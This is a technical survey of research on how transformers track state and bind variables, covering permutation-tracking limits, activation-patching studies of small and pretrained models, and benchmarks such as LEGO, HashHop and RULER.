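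The limit for S<sub>5</sub> assumes that the complexity class NC<sup>1</sup> contains problems outside the class TC<sup>0</sup>, which computer scientists widely believe but have not proved. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can count inputs. NC<sup>1</sup> contains the problems that circuits of simpler gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Combining permutations from S<sub>5</sub> is among the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup>, because every other problem in the class reduces to it.

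Liu and colleagues proved that, if the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track S<sub>5</sub> for sequences of every length. The theorem allows the width to grow polynomially with the length and limits numerical precision to a logarithmic number of bits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for transformers from an earlier result that places them in TC<sup>0</sup>. It also proves this limit for S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that might seem better suited to tracking state because they process text in sequence.

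Merrill and colleagues also show how the problem appears in ordinary Python, where one line can swap two elements of a list:

```
x = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]
```

A program with only one variable can be this hard, depending on which updates it allows. Predicting where one ball ends up after any possible series of swaps already requires solving the S<sub>5</sub> problem, so a single variable would meet the same limit if each line replaced its value by looking it up in a table of five entries.

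Doubling takes about seven rounds for 100 permutations and eight for 200, so a model of ordinary depth can handle fairly long sequences. The theorem concerns what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which may be more than it learns in training. Merrill and colleagues trained models on three groups with 60 members each and measured how many layers they needed for more than 90% accuracy. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences of even permutations of five objects, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers for longer sequences from a solvable group in which order matters, even though the theory doesn't require more layers there. It isn't clear whether a fixed-depth transformer can't represent a solution for that group or training failed to find one. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each step, learned all three groups with one layer.

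### What trained models do with permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these strategies inside trained models. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects and another million for five objects. They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes to give the arrangement after every step. Some models had already trained on ordinary text, and others started from scratch.

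Each candidate strategy should produce a different pattern under activation patching. In the experiment, the first permutation in a sequence is changed, the model is run on the altered sequence, and the original activations are then restored at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen point. With eight permutations, a model that takes one step per layer needs the restored stretch to reach position 1 at the start, then positions 2, 3, 4 and so on in later layers, to recover its original answer. A model that doubles the number of permutations it combines at each layer needs the stretch to reach positions 1, 2, 4 and 8, since after two layers the fourth position holds the combined effect of the first four permutations. A model that computes everything in a fixed number of layers would show an abrupt change at one layer.

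The trained models fell into two groups. In one, patching gave the doubling pattern, and with each layer a probe for the correct arrangement became accurate on sequences roughly twice as long. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. These models store the combined effect of a stretch of permutations, so most positions in the intermediate layers don't hold a state that the program ever passed through.

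The other group first computed the arrangement's parity, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. Parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving three of six for three objects or 60 of 120 for five. The models then computed the remaining information by doubling. Several findings support this account of the parity-associative algorithm. Linear probes could read parity from early layers, whereas in the first group they could read it only at the last layer or not at all. Some early attention heads concentrated on the odd permutations, and restoring only part of the relevant activations produced arrangements with the wrong parity.

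Models using either method were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the purely associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong.

The order of training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity method. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had first trained on text, and the parity method if they hadn't. Model size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome. Training a model to predict parity first led it to the parity method, while training from scratch on artificial documents with recurring topics always led to the associative algorithm. In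 *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li told MIT that models incorporate heuristics they use early in training into their later mechanisms.

These experiments are good evidence that transformers can learn to track state by doubling. The absence of one-step-per-layer models is not very surprising, because following 100 permutations that way would take about 100 layers, and no GPT-2 or Pythia model has nearly that many. A model with enough layers for both strategies would be a fairer test. Li and colleagues caution that matching an algorithm's expected pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the algorithm. Their models also received the correct arrangement after every step in training, which ordinary text rarely provides.

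Pretrained models appear to behave differently on problems in English. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described seven boxes and a series of changes in which objects were put in, removed or moved, then asked what one box contained. Probes at CodeLlama 13B's final token identified the objects in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but located objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model apparently gathered the relevant objects in parallel after processing the question. It didn't seem to apply the changes one after another, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to read at earlier layers.

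Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because their text names each object whenever it moves. "Remove the jar from Box 2" identifies the object to drop, whereas an instruction to swap positions 1 and 3 doesn't identify the objects there. If so, a program with lines such as `x = 7` might also encourage a model to find the latest relevant line, while one that shuffles variables would force it to combine the steps. The models and training differ too, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

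### LEGO, HashHop and RULER

Several well-known tasks use generated assignments or close relatives of them, but they measure different things.

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced the LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations) task. A typical problem is `a = +1; b = -a; e = +b; d = -f; c = +d; f = +e`, and the model must give the value of every variable. The clauses come in random order, so `d` refers to `f` before `f` has a value, which Python wouldn't allow. The clauses form a chain in which each variable after `a` copies the previous variable's value and keeps or reverses its sign. A harder version applies permutations of three objects. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) treats LEGO as state tracking, while *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional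 Reasoning* (2026) also describes it as moving through a graph. Both descriptions fit because the model has to find the next clause and apply its operation.

The basic version of LEGO has an exact shortcut for the last variable in the chain, `c` in this example. It is the only variable that appears once, and its value is +1 if the number of minus signs is even. There are two, so `c` is +1. Models trained from random weights learned this last variable before almost all the others, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were counting minus signs. The shortcut would fail if a problem included a distractor chain with its own minus signs, but LEGO problems contain only one chain.

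Experiments with LEGO also give some evidence that models work one hop at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT, a similar model with the same weights in every layer, on the first six variables of a 12-variable chain. BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable, whereas ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth. Probes also showed that ALBERT resolved variables at a steadier rate from layer to layer. Reusing the same layer apparently makes a model more likely to repeat the same step. However, both models can read text in either direction, so the result may not carry over to language models that read only from left to right.

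*HashHop* (2024), from the AI company Magic, tests chained copying without any code. The prompt contains shuffled pairs of random strings, such as H1 → H2 and H2 → H3, and the model must either write out the whole chain or go straight from H1 to H3. In *100M Token Context Windows*, Magic also proposes going directly from the first string to the sixth, which is five hops. Random strings have no meaning for a model to exploit, but most tokenizers split each one into several pieces, so a wrong answer could come from following the wrong link or from miscopying a string.

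*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long texts, includes a task called variable tracking. Statements such as `VAR X1 = 12345`, `VAR X2 = X1` and `VAR X3 = X2` are scattered among irrelevant sentences, and the model must list every variable that holds 12345. This is also a copying chain, but the question gives a value and asks for the variables, and the answer takes many tokens. *Expansion Span* (2024) notes that the default setting has one chain of four hops. With only one chain, a model could get full marks by listing every variable it finds, without checking how they connect.

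Adding a second chain makes that shortcut wrong, but a model that uses it may still score well, because Hsieh and colleagues check only whether the expected names appear in the output. In their tests, adding chains or hops lowered the accuracy of Yi-34B, an open model, which sometimes returned variables from the wrong chain. With more hops, its accuracy also fell steadily as the text grew longer. These scores depend on both searching a long text and following assignments, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't bind variables.

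| Task | Program type | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO | Copying chain with an operation at each hop | The value of every variable |
| HashHop | Copying chain | A random string, or the whole chain of strings |
| RULER variable tracking | Copying chain | All the names that hold a value |
| Li and colleagues' sequences | Permutation of several objects | The arrangement after every step |

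None of the first three tasks reassigns a variable, so a model could solve all of them and still fail on `a = 3; b = a; a = 7; print(b)`.

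## A small transformer trained on chains of variable assignments

Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer only on copying chains, then used activation patching to follow a digit from the line that introduces it to the model's answer. They also examined the model at many points during training, which shows when the parts of its method appeared relative to each other. Their account of how a transformer can learn to dereference a variable is one of the most detailed, though a few of their results don't fit the route they describe.

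### The programs and the model

Each program has 17 lines: 16 assignments and a query. A shortened one looks like this:

```
d = 2
k = 5
b = 8
m = d
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`. The chain runs from `z` to `q` to `b` to 8, so the referential depth is three, and the lines for `d`, `k` and `m` are distractors. Names are single lowercase letters and values are single digits. Each assignment takes four tokens: a name, an equals sign, a name or digit, and a line break.

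The generator assigns a digit on the first line because there is no variable to copy yet. On each later line, it assigns a digit 30% of the time and copies an earlier variable 70% of the time. It chooses the variable to copy with probability proportional to the cube of the length of the chain behind it, and chooses the variable for the query in the same way. It then discards programs so that depths 1 to 4 are equally common. Of the 500,000 programs, 450,000 were for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing.

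The model has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers per position, and 37.8 million parameters. Its training started from random weights and consisted of 15 passes through the training programs, with no other text or code.

### How the sampling method taught a shortcut

Accuracy on the test programs rose in two jumps, with a long plateau between them:

| Phase | Training steps | Test accuracy | What the model did |
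|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | about 12% | Guessed a digit |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Gave the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then above 99.9% | Followed the chain |

In phase 1, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and guessing among ten digits would score 10%. In phase 2, it correctly answered over 90% of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. If it did little better than guessing on the rest, an overall score of 56% would mean that roughly half of all programs had their answer on line 1.

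Weighting variables by the cube of their chain length explains why so many did. Suppose a program starts with `a = 4`, `b = a` and `c = 9`. The chains behind these variables have lengths 1, 2 and 1, so their weights are 1, 8 and 1. If the next line copies a variable, the value has a 90% chance of coming from line 1, compared with 67% if all three variables had equal weights. If that next line is `d = b`, the new chain has length 3 and a weight of 27, which raises the chance for the following copy to 97%. A chain that starts on line 1 can begin growing before the others, and the cubic weights make later chains very unlikely to overtake it.

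Wu and colleagues chose the cube to block a different shortcut. With simpler sampling, a model could find the answer by picking the longest chain, so they wanted each program to contain several long chains. This made chain length a less useful clue but made the digit's position a very good one. Spreading the starting digits evenly over the lines would have prevented this second shortcut. The model improved more slowly on one-hop programs in phase 2 because their answer could be on any line.

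Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a reason why a model can stay on such a plateau for so long and then improve abruptly. An attention head scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the score s of the right token according to

∂L/∂s = A (∂L/∂A − Σ<sub>k</sub> A<sub>k</sub> ∂L/∂A<sub>k</sub>)

where L is the model's error, A is the attention that the right token already receives, and the sum runs over all the tokens. If 99.9% of the attention goes to a wrong token, A is at most 0.001 and the correction is tiny. Once the attention loosens, A grows, the corrections grow with it, and learning speeds up. In their own experiments on small programs, the attention first settled on tokens such as `=` and `;`. Attention fixed on line 1 could have the same effect, but nobody has measured this in the model that Wu and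 colleagues trained.

### Following the 8 to the answer

Wu and colleagues traced the 8 in `b = 8` by making a counterfactual program that differed only in that digit, for example `b = 3`. They patched residual-stream vectors from the `b = 3` run into the original run, one layer and position at a time, and checked whether the model answered 3.

Repeating this over many test programs gives a success rate for each layer and position. The patches that worked were on the right-hand sides of the lines in the chain, the name in the query, and the colon after it, where the model gives its answer. To find which attention heads moved the digit, the researchers also patched the output of one head at a time, using only programs on which the shortcuts fail, those whose answer came after line 2.

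In the lower layers, the new digit has an effect only at its source, the right-hand side of `b = 8`. Head 5 of layer 6 then moves it to the `b` in `q = b`, with a smaller contribution from head 7 of layer 7. Head 2 of layer 7, head 3 of layer 8 and head 4 of layer 9 are mainly responsible for the next two hops, to the `q` in `z = q` and then to the `z` in the query. The digit is at that `z` by layer 10, and heads 2, 3 and 7 of layer 11 move it to the colon. Head 3 of layer 8 contributes to both middle hops, which suggests that the model represents its intermediate results similarly at each step.

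These parts of the route also formed in order during training. Patches began to work first for one-hop programs and then for two-hop programs. The positions needed for deeper chains developed later and had weaker effects.

The two programs in a pair differ only in a digit, so this experiment can find only components that carry the digit. Before a head can bring the 8 to `q = b`, the model has to identify `b = 8` as the line to read from. Any head that does this by moving variable names would give the same output in both programs, so patching it would change nothing. The first five layers may therefore do essential work that this experiment doesn't detect.

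### Names and digits in separate parts of a vector

A head could find the right line if the vector at the 8 also recorded that this digit belongs to `b`. Wu and colleagues looked for this information in the vectors entering layer 6 at the right-hand sides of lines. They reduced the vectors from 512 dimensions to their 256 main directions of variation. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the digit on the right of the line and another to predict the name on the left, penalizing each for using more directions. The digit classifier used 10 directions and the name classifier 26.

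They then swapped only those directions between paired programs. Swapping the 10 digit directions had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the 26 name directions changed which variable the model looked up in 87.08%. This is much better evidence than the classifiers' accuracy alone, because it shows that the model uses both kinds of information and can combine a name from one program with a digit from another. As a control, swapping the same number of random directions would show how much of the effect depends on these particular ones.

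Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a similar arrangement in a much smaller model, with two layers and one head in each. It had to solve problems such as `c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?`, with addition modulo 59. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name just before it, so the vector at 17 also holds `b`. The position that gives the answer picks up the names in the sum. In the second layer, that position attends to the number with the matching name, and the final MLP does the addition. Exoo and colleagues also checked the matching step in the model's weights and found that the score between two stored names is highest when they are the same. This is good independent support for lookup by name, but each problem needs only one hop, so the model never has to follow a chain.

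### The line-1 shortcut in the finished model

Patching shows that the model kept the shortcut even after it had learned a method that works for every program. When the answer to a program with two or more hops is on line 1, the digit moves to the colon in the first layer without passing through the lines in between. Until the end of training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of the programs with a line-1 answer. For one-hop programs with a line-1 answer, the model seems to use both the shortcut and the general method. The corresponding shortcut for line 2 faded after early training.

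Wu and colleagues also tested the model on programs with between 2 and 25 assignments, although it had trained only on programs with 16. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high at all lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 assignments or more than 17. A model that used the general method for every program should not fail on line 1 in particular, so this behavioural result confirms the patching evidence.

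The shortcut probably depends on the distance between the digit on line 1 and the final colon, which is exactly 64 tokens in every training program. The model's position encoding lets a head attend to tokens a certain distance back. Each added or removed line changes the digit's distance by four tokens, so a head that attends 64 tokens back would soon miss it.

However, distance doesn't explain everything. On programs with more hops than in training, accuracy also fell faster when the answer was on line 1. A rule that always gave the line-1 digit would be right whenever the answer was on line 1, however long the chain was, so something about the chain must affect whether the model gives that digit. The experiments don't show what that is.

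The researchers say the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary, but the model has no advance signal of which programs require this, so a simpler arrangement seems more likely. The line-1 digit could be a default answer that reaches the colon early, and the late heads could replace it when they retrieve a digit from another line. The default was already right for about half of the training programs, so training would have put little pressure on the general method to handle chains that start on line 1.

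### Chains too long for the route

The patching results on four-hop programs don't fit the idea that the digit moves one line at a time. Patching in a new digit has an effect at its source and at the line that copies it, but not later in the chain. The model still answers almost all of these programs correctly, so the digit must reach the answer by a route that this experiment doesn't detect.

Accuracy also stayed high on chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the answer wasn't on the first lines, although the model had trained on four hops at most. Moving a digit along a 13-hop chain one line at a time takes 14 moves (12 between lines, one to the name in the query and one to the colon), but the model has only 12 layers.

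The model could be combining references, much as in the doubling method. If the line for `z` already pointed two or three lines up its chain, a head could fetch the digit from there and skip the lines in between. Replacing the digit would then have no effect on the skipped lines, which is what happened in the four-hop programs. Patching with a redirected reference, say `q = k` instead of `q = b`, would test this explanation.

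Small transformers can learn something like this. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) trained 24 from scratch on similar programs, with chains of up to 8 or 16 lines. Each model reused the same two layers several times, for a total depth of 4 to 16 layers. At every layer, the researchers measured how far along a chain a linear probe could identify which chain a line belonged to, and how many lines back attention reached. In 108 of 165 layer steps, the probe's range grew by exactly as many lines as attention reached back. It grew by more in 8 steps and by less in 49.

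One 12-layer model attended only to the previous line of the chain and advanced one line per layer for seven layers. An 8-layer model attended up to six lines back in its later layers. Each line accumulated the names of one or two earlier variables per layer, so the number of names did not strictly double. The models were passing along which chain a line belonged to. Replacing the digit at the start of the chain would not have revealed this, because that information doesn't depend on the digit.

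The high accuracy on 13-hop chains doesn't prove that the model follows 13 references. If those test programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain left only three other lines, and so very few wrong digits. The queried chain would also have been by far the longest. A model could then score well with rough rules. Longer programs with several chains of equal length would be a better test.

### Is the residual stream an addressable memory?

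Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, like a computer's, in which an address gives the location of a value without determining the value. In this model, the name works as the address and the digit as the contents. The comparison explains why the name and digit can be swapped separately. It also fits another test, in which the researchers left 10% of the name-digit combinations out of training. The resulting model was about as accurate as the original, as expected if any name can label any digit.

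Such a memory doesn't have to contain a complete program state. To look for one, the researchers trained linear probes to read the value of every variable so far from the vector at the end of each line. Probes on the best layer gave the right value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the whole state for 8.90% of lines. The second figure probably overstates how well the model tracks program state, because the state after line 1 is only a single digit. If the score covers all 16 lines equally, line 1 makes up 6.25% of the total, so a probe that could read little beyond it would score about as well.

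The low scores are good evidence that the model doesn't keep a table of all its variables at the end of each line, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. They don't rule out a table spread over many positions, with each line holding its own entry. The model can select the relevant variables only at the query, because attention runs only leftwards and the query comes last. When it processes `m = d`, it has no information about whether the query will be about `z`, so it has to treat this line just as it treats `q = b`. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model is more efficient because it tracks only the variables it needs for the answer, but this can't be true of the assignment lines.

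Patching suggests that the digit never reaches the third and fourth lines of a long chain. If so, those lines may hold only a reference, and the model may have no stored value for their variables unless the query is about them.

A computer can also overwrite its memory, but the experiments don't test whether this model can do anything equivalent. The published grammar allows a program to assign the same letter twice, and under the task's definition the most recent assignment counts. But the description of the sampling doesn't mention repeats, and the example programs assign each letter only once. If the generator drew every name at random from all 26 letters, over 99% of programs would reuse at least one, so this detail greatly affects what the model was trained on. The reported results don't separate programs with a reassignment from those without one.

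The mechanism would handle `a = 3; b = a; a = 7`, because `a` changes only after `b` has copied its value. But in `a = 3; a = 7; b = a`, two lines assign a value to `a` before `b` copies it, and a head that matches only names cannot distinguish between them. It would also need information about which assignment is more recent.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment. Wu and colleagues trained the model with six random seeds, and accuracy went through the same three phases each time, but they performed their interventions on only one of these runs. The programs are also unusually regular. Unlike in ordinary code, every value is one digit that the model copies and never computes, and the name is always two tokens before the value, so an attention head can find the name by position.

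Training only on these programs shows what a transformer can learn, but a model trained on ordinary text may solve the same task differently. Jin and colleagues found that 13 pretrained models could reliably follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, the value stayed where the program introduced it until about layer 32 of 36, then moved directly to the query rather than along the chain.

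## Locating variable binding inside pretrained models

A model trained on ordinary text and code uses the same components for many tasks, so researchers first have to find the ones that handle variables. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to do this with arithmetic on assigned variables, in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. They gave LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, two-digit values for `x` and `y` and asked for a sum or a difference. They expected a few components to copy the value of `x` to the final token, where later components would combine it with `y`.

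### Two requirements for a component that copies a value

Suppose `x` is 53, `y` is 21 and the question is `x + y`, so the answer is 74. If a researcher patches in activations from a run where `x` is 33, the model's answer should change to 54. This first requirement is called value dependence. A component that copies `x` to the final token would pass this test, but so would one that writes the answer.

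The second requirement, operation invariance, separates them. Here the patch comes from a run with the same numbers but the question `x - y`. The value of `x` is still 53, so patching a component that copies that value should leave the answer at 74.

| Patch taken from a run with | Output if the component copies `x` | Output if it writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 33`, `y = 21`, `x + y` | 54 | 54 |
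| `x = 53`, `y = 21`, `x - y` | 74 | 32 |

LLaMA-13B has 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLPs, far too many to test every combination. Davies and colleagues therefore gave each component a weight w between 0 and 1 and replaced its output at the final token with

w · v + (1 − w) · v<sub>alt</sub>

where v is its output in the original run and v<sub>alt</sub> its output in the other run. They adjusted the weights until the model's answers met both requirements, with a penalty for patching many components, and then rounded each weight to 0 or 1. An answer counted as correct if its first digit was right.

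The search selected nine attention heads and one MLP. Patching these ten components produced the answer for the new value of `x` in 84% of tests. When only the operation changed, patching kept the original answer in 82% of tests. Without patching, the rates were 18% and 91%. The components also passed both tests for multiplication, which the search did not use (84% and 91%). This is good evidence that the components deliver a value that several operations can use.

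When the search used only the first requirement, it selected ten MLPs, nearly all in the later layers. They scored 93% on value dependence but 11% on operation invariance, probably because they write the final answer. One MLP, in layer 27, appears in both sets, so it may do more than copy.

A counterfactual pair that differs only in a value can pick out any step between that value and the output. To isolate one step, a dataset also needs pairs that change a later step without changing the result of the step being studied. For example, two programs in an execution-prediction dataset could be identical until the end, where they apply different operations to the tracked variable.

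Both requirements concern what a component writes, not how the model found the 53. The model could have matched the name `x` or taken the first number in the prompt. Swapping the names on the two assignments while leaving the numbers in place would help distinguish these explanations.

### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how a model keeps track of which value goes with which name. The main task used prompts written as sentences. For example, one prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors for both members of the pair, so Alice and France share one label and Bob and Thailand share another. The model would then answer by finding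 the country with the same label as Bob.

In their account, the vector for attribute a (here a country) in pair k is a simple sum:

Γ<sub>A</sub>(a, k) = f<sub>A</sub>(a) + b<sub>A</sub>(k)

The first term represents the country and the second represents the label. The vector for a person is a similar sum.

If this is right, averaging the vectors for the first and second countries over many prompts and subtracting the first average from the second should cancel out the particular countries and leave the difference between the labels. Feng and Steinhardt computed this difference using 500 samples from a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now matched each person with the other country. Swapping the labels on the people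 as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

Labels taken from one task also worked in another. With three pairs, accuracy on the countries task was 88% with its own labels, 80% with labels from a task about fruits, and 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 33% for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

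None of these experiments used code. The idea extends easily to `a = 3; b = 5`, where `a` and 3 would share one label and `b` and 5 another. With `a = 3; a = 7`, though, it has the same difficulty as matching by name, because `a` belongs to two pairs and the labels don't show which pair is current.

### Finding a value by position, name or pointer

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced in more detail how a model reaches the answer. Their prompts described the contents of seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", then ended with "Box F contains the". No objects moved between boxes. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that on its own matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing.

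The heads form four groups. The first operates at the box's earlier mention and gathers information about that part of the sentence. The second operates at the box label in the question and finds the correct object's position in the list. The third carries this position to the final token, and the fourth uses it to attend to the object and copy its name.

To show that these heads carry position, Prakash and colleagues used Davies and colleagues' method. In one pair of prompts, the original question is about the first box, and the other is about the third box in a prompt with entirely different objects and labels. If a head carries position, patching it should make the model name the third object in the original prompt. About 70% of the heads in the two middle groups carried positional information.

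The descriptions of individual heads are less certain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including several of the researchers who had described the circuit, had AI systems re-examine its heads. The systems identified several heads in the last group whose behaviour did not consistently match the published description.

The wording of the prompts may also have favoured a mechanism based on position. In "The apple is in Box F", the object comes before the label. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at `apple` can't contain the F, and an attention head can't find the right object by matching the box label. In `a = 3`, the name comes first, so the vector at `3` can contain the name `a`, as it did in the small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch on assignments.

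Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested position against two alternatives, which they call lexical and reflexive. One prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the final-token vector from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The result depends on what that vector contains:

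| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: "the second pair" | jam |
| Name (lexical): "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Direct pointer (reflexive) to "pie" | pie |

The model used position, names and pointers to find the answer. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of cases in the middle, where the model often chose an item close to the right position. Names and pointers had more influence there. Names mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and pointers when it was the first. A formula combining all three predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored about 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely.

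The pattern held for nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and for two of those models on all ten tasks. For code, it suggests that a model could look up a variable by position alone in a two-line program but not in one with 20 assignments. A dataset of very short programs could therefore mislead researchers about how a model handles longer ones.

The components responsible for binding can also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters on sentences that pair names with cities. In one model, disabling five attention heads chosen for attending to the right city lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Disabling heads chosen the same way in OLMoE changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, while disabling a set of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 37.6 points.

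### What a model stores when the boxes change

In most programs, values change between the first assignment and the question. The box problems Tang and colleagues used include such changes. Their main model, CodeLlama-13B, had been trained heavily on code, but the prompts were in English.

Their probes read the queried box far more accurately than the whole state (nearly 90% versus under 30%), and a large gap remains after accounting for the harder whole-state task. A probe for the queried box only has to decide whether an object is in it, so guessing scores about 50%. A probe for the whole state must choose among seven boxes and "nowhere", so guessing scores about 12%. The first probe therefore covers about 80% of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy, and the second at most about 20%.

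The model could still represent the complete state at some other position, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Tang and colleagues checked the sentences describing each change and found no running record there of the affected box's contents. This supports their view that the model gathers the changes only when it reaches the question.

The activations may still contain everything needed to work out the state. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used short stories in which people move around and carry objects. One decoder read each person's location and who held each object from a model's activations, then applied the rule that an object is wherever its holder is. It located objects with 98.1% accuracy, and another version reached 99.6%. Because the decoder applied the rule itself, its accuracy doesn't show that the language model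 had done so. A probe's score can depend heavily on the computation the probe performs.

Tang and colleagues found that the model processes the addition of an object to a box much as it processes the original description. It uses partly different heads for the two but passes positions along in the same part of the residual stream. Removing an object works differently. A sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" lowered the jar's rank among the possible answers even when the question was about another box.

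Probes at both the object's name and the box number could detect that the object had been removed. Erasing this information at the object's name, but not at the box number, brought the object back into the model's answer. The model therefore seems to use a tag on the object that suppresses it for every box. This shortcut always works on the original dataset because each object is in only one box.

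The finding predicts specific mistakes. In one test, both Box 0 and Box 3 contain a pill, the text removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. A model that suppresses the word "pill" everywhere will leave it out. Tang and colleagues tried 300 prompts for each of three such situations:

| Object wrongly left out (%) | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The same object is in two boxes, and the text removes one | 56 | 27 |
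| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84 | 49 |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62 | 1 |

The first row is the cleanest test. In the second, the instruction makes no sense as written, and a model might reasonably treat the box it names as a mistake. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about 73% of CodeLlama's failures in the first row but only 24% in the third, probably because the model must also work out which instruction came last. Llama 3.1 70B almost never failed the third test, so it must have some way to override the tag.

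### One swap between two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different change, a swap. In their example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The model then reads that the items in Box S and Box R are swapped, and has to predict what Box R contains. It could update both boxes when it reads the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it reaches the question, by looking up Box S in place of Box R.

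Oh and Demberg's results favour the second method. By patching Gemma 2 9B, they found that the word "sock" influences the answer directly from its original sentence, while information about the boxes travels through the swap sentence. They also patched the full stop after the swap, where the model might store an updated state. This had a smaller effect than patching the colon where the model answers, and mainly changed the answer for one box. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the answer has to pass through the colon under either method. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative, though a state spread over several positions could also produce it.

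They then identified 38 of the model's 672 heads that reached 89% accuracy on the task by themselves, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads seems to select the place to read from. When they changed only where this group attended, the score of the object at the new place rose by 6.79. In a control where the other prompt contained different objects in the same places, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26, so the heads were selecting a place and not carrying an object's name.

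An attention head's focus depends on how well a query vector at the current position matches a key vector at each earlier one. Oh and Demberg tested whether these vectors contain matching binding IDs. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the ID in the query made the heads attend mainly to a different pair in 47% of cases, and changing it in the keys did so in 31%. If the heads match IDs, changing both should cancel out, and the figure fell to 12%, compared with 6% for a random change. In two Llama models, the keys mattered much more than the query, and changing both did not cancel out. The effects in Gemma 3 12B were close to those of random changes, so the evidence for matching IDs comes mostly from Gemma 2 9B.

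### Running state or retrieval at the question

The two studies of boxes with changing contents agree on the main point. Both found that models do much of the computation when they reach the question, and neither found a model that rewrites the whole state after each change. Oh and Demberg say their result fits the earlier one.

Tang and colleagues describe a model that collects objects in parallel and suppresses the removed ones, whereas Oh and Demberg describe a chain of steps from Box R to Box S and then to the sock.

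The task is the more likely reason. A removal names the object, so the model can tag that word, but the swap names only the boxes, so the model has to find the object through them. The studies used different models, but most came from the same two families, Gemma and Llama. Within each study, the models used a similar general method, although the two families differed in how their heads matched binding IDs.

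Nobody has run both tasks on the same model, so this explanation remains untested. A direct comparison could give a model two prompts that describe the same change, one as swapping the items in Box R and Box S, and the other as moving the rabbit to Box S and the sock to Box R. If the model used a chain of steps for the first prompt and a tag for the second, the wording would explain the difference.

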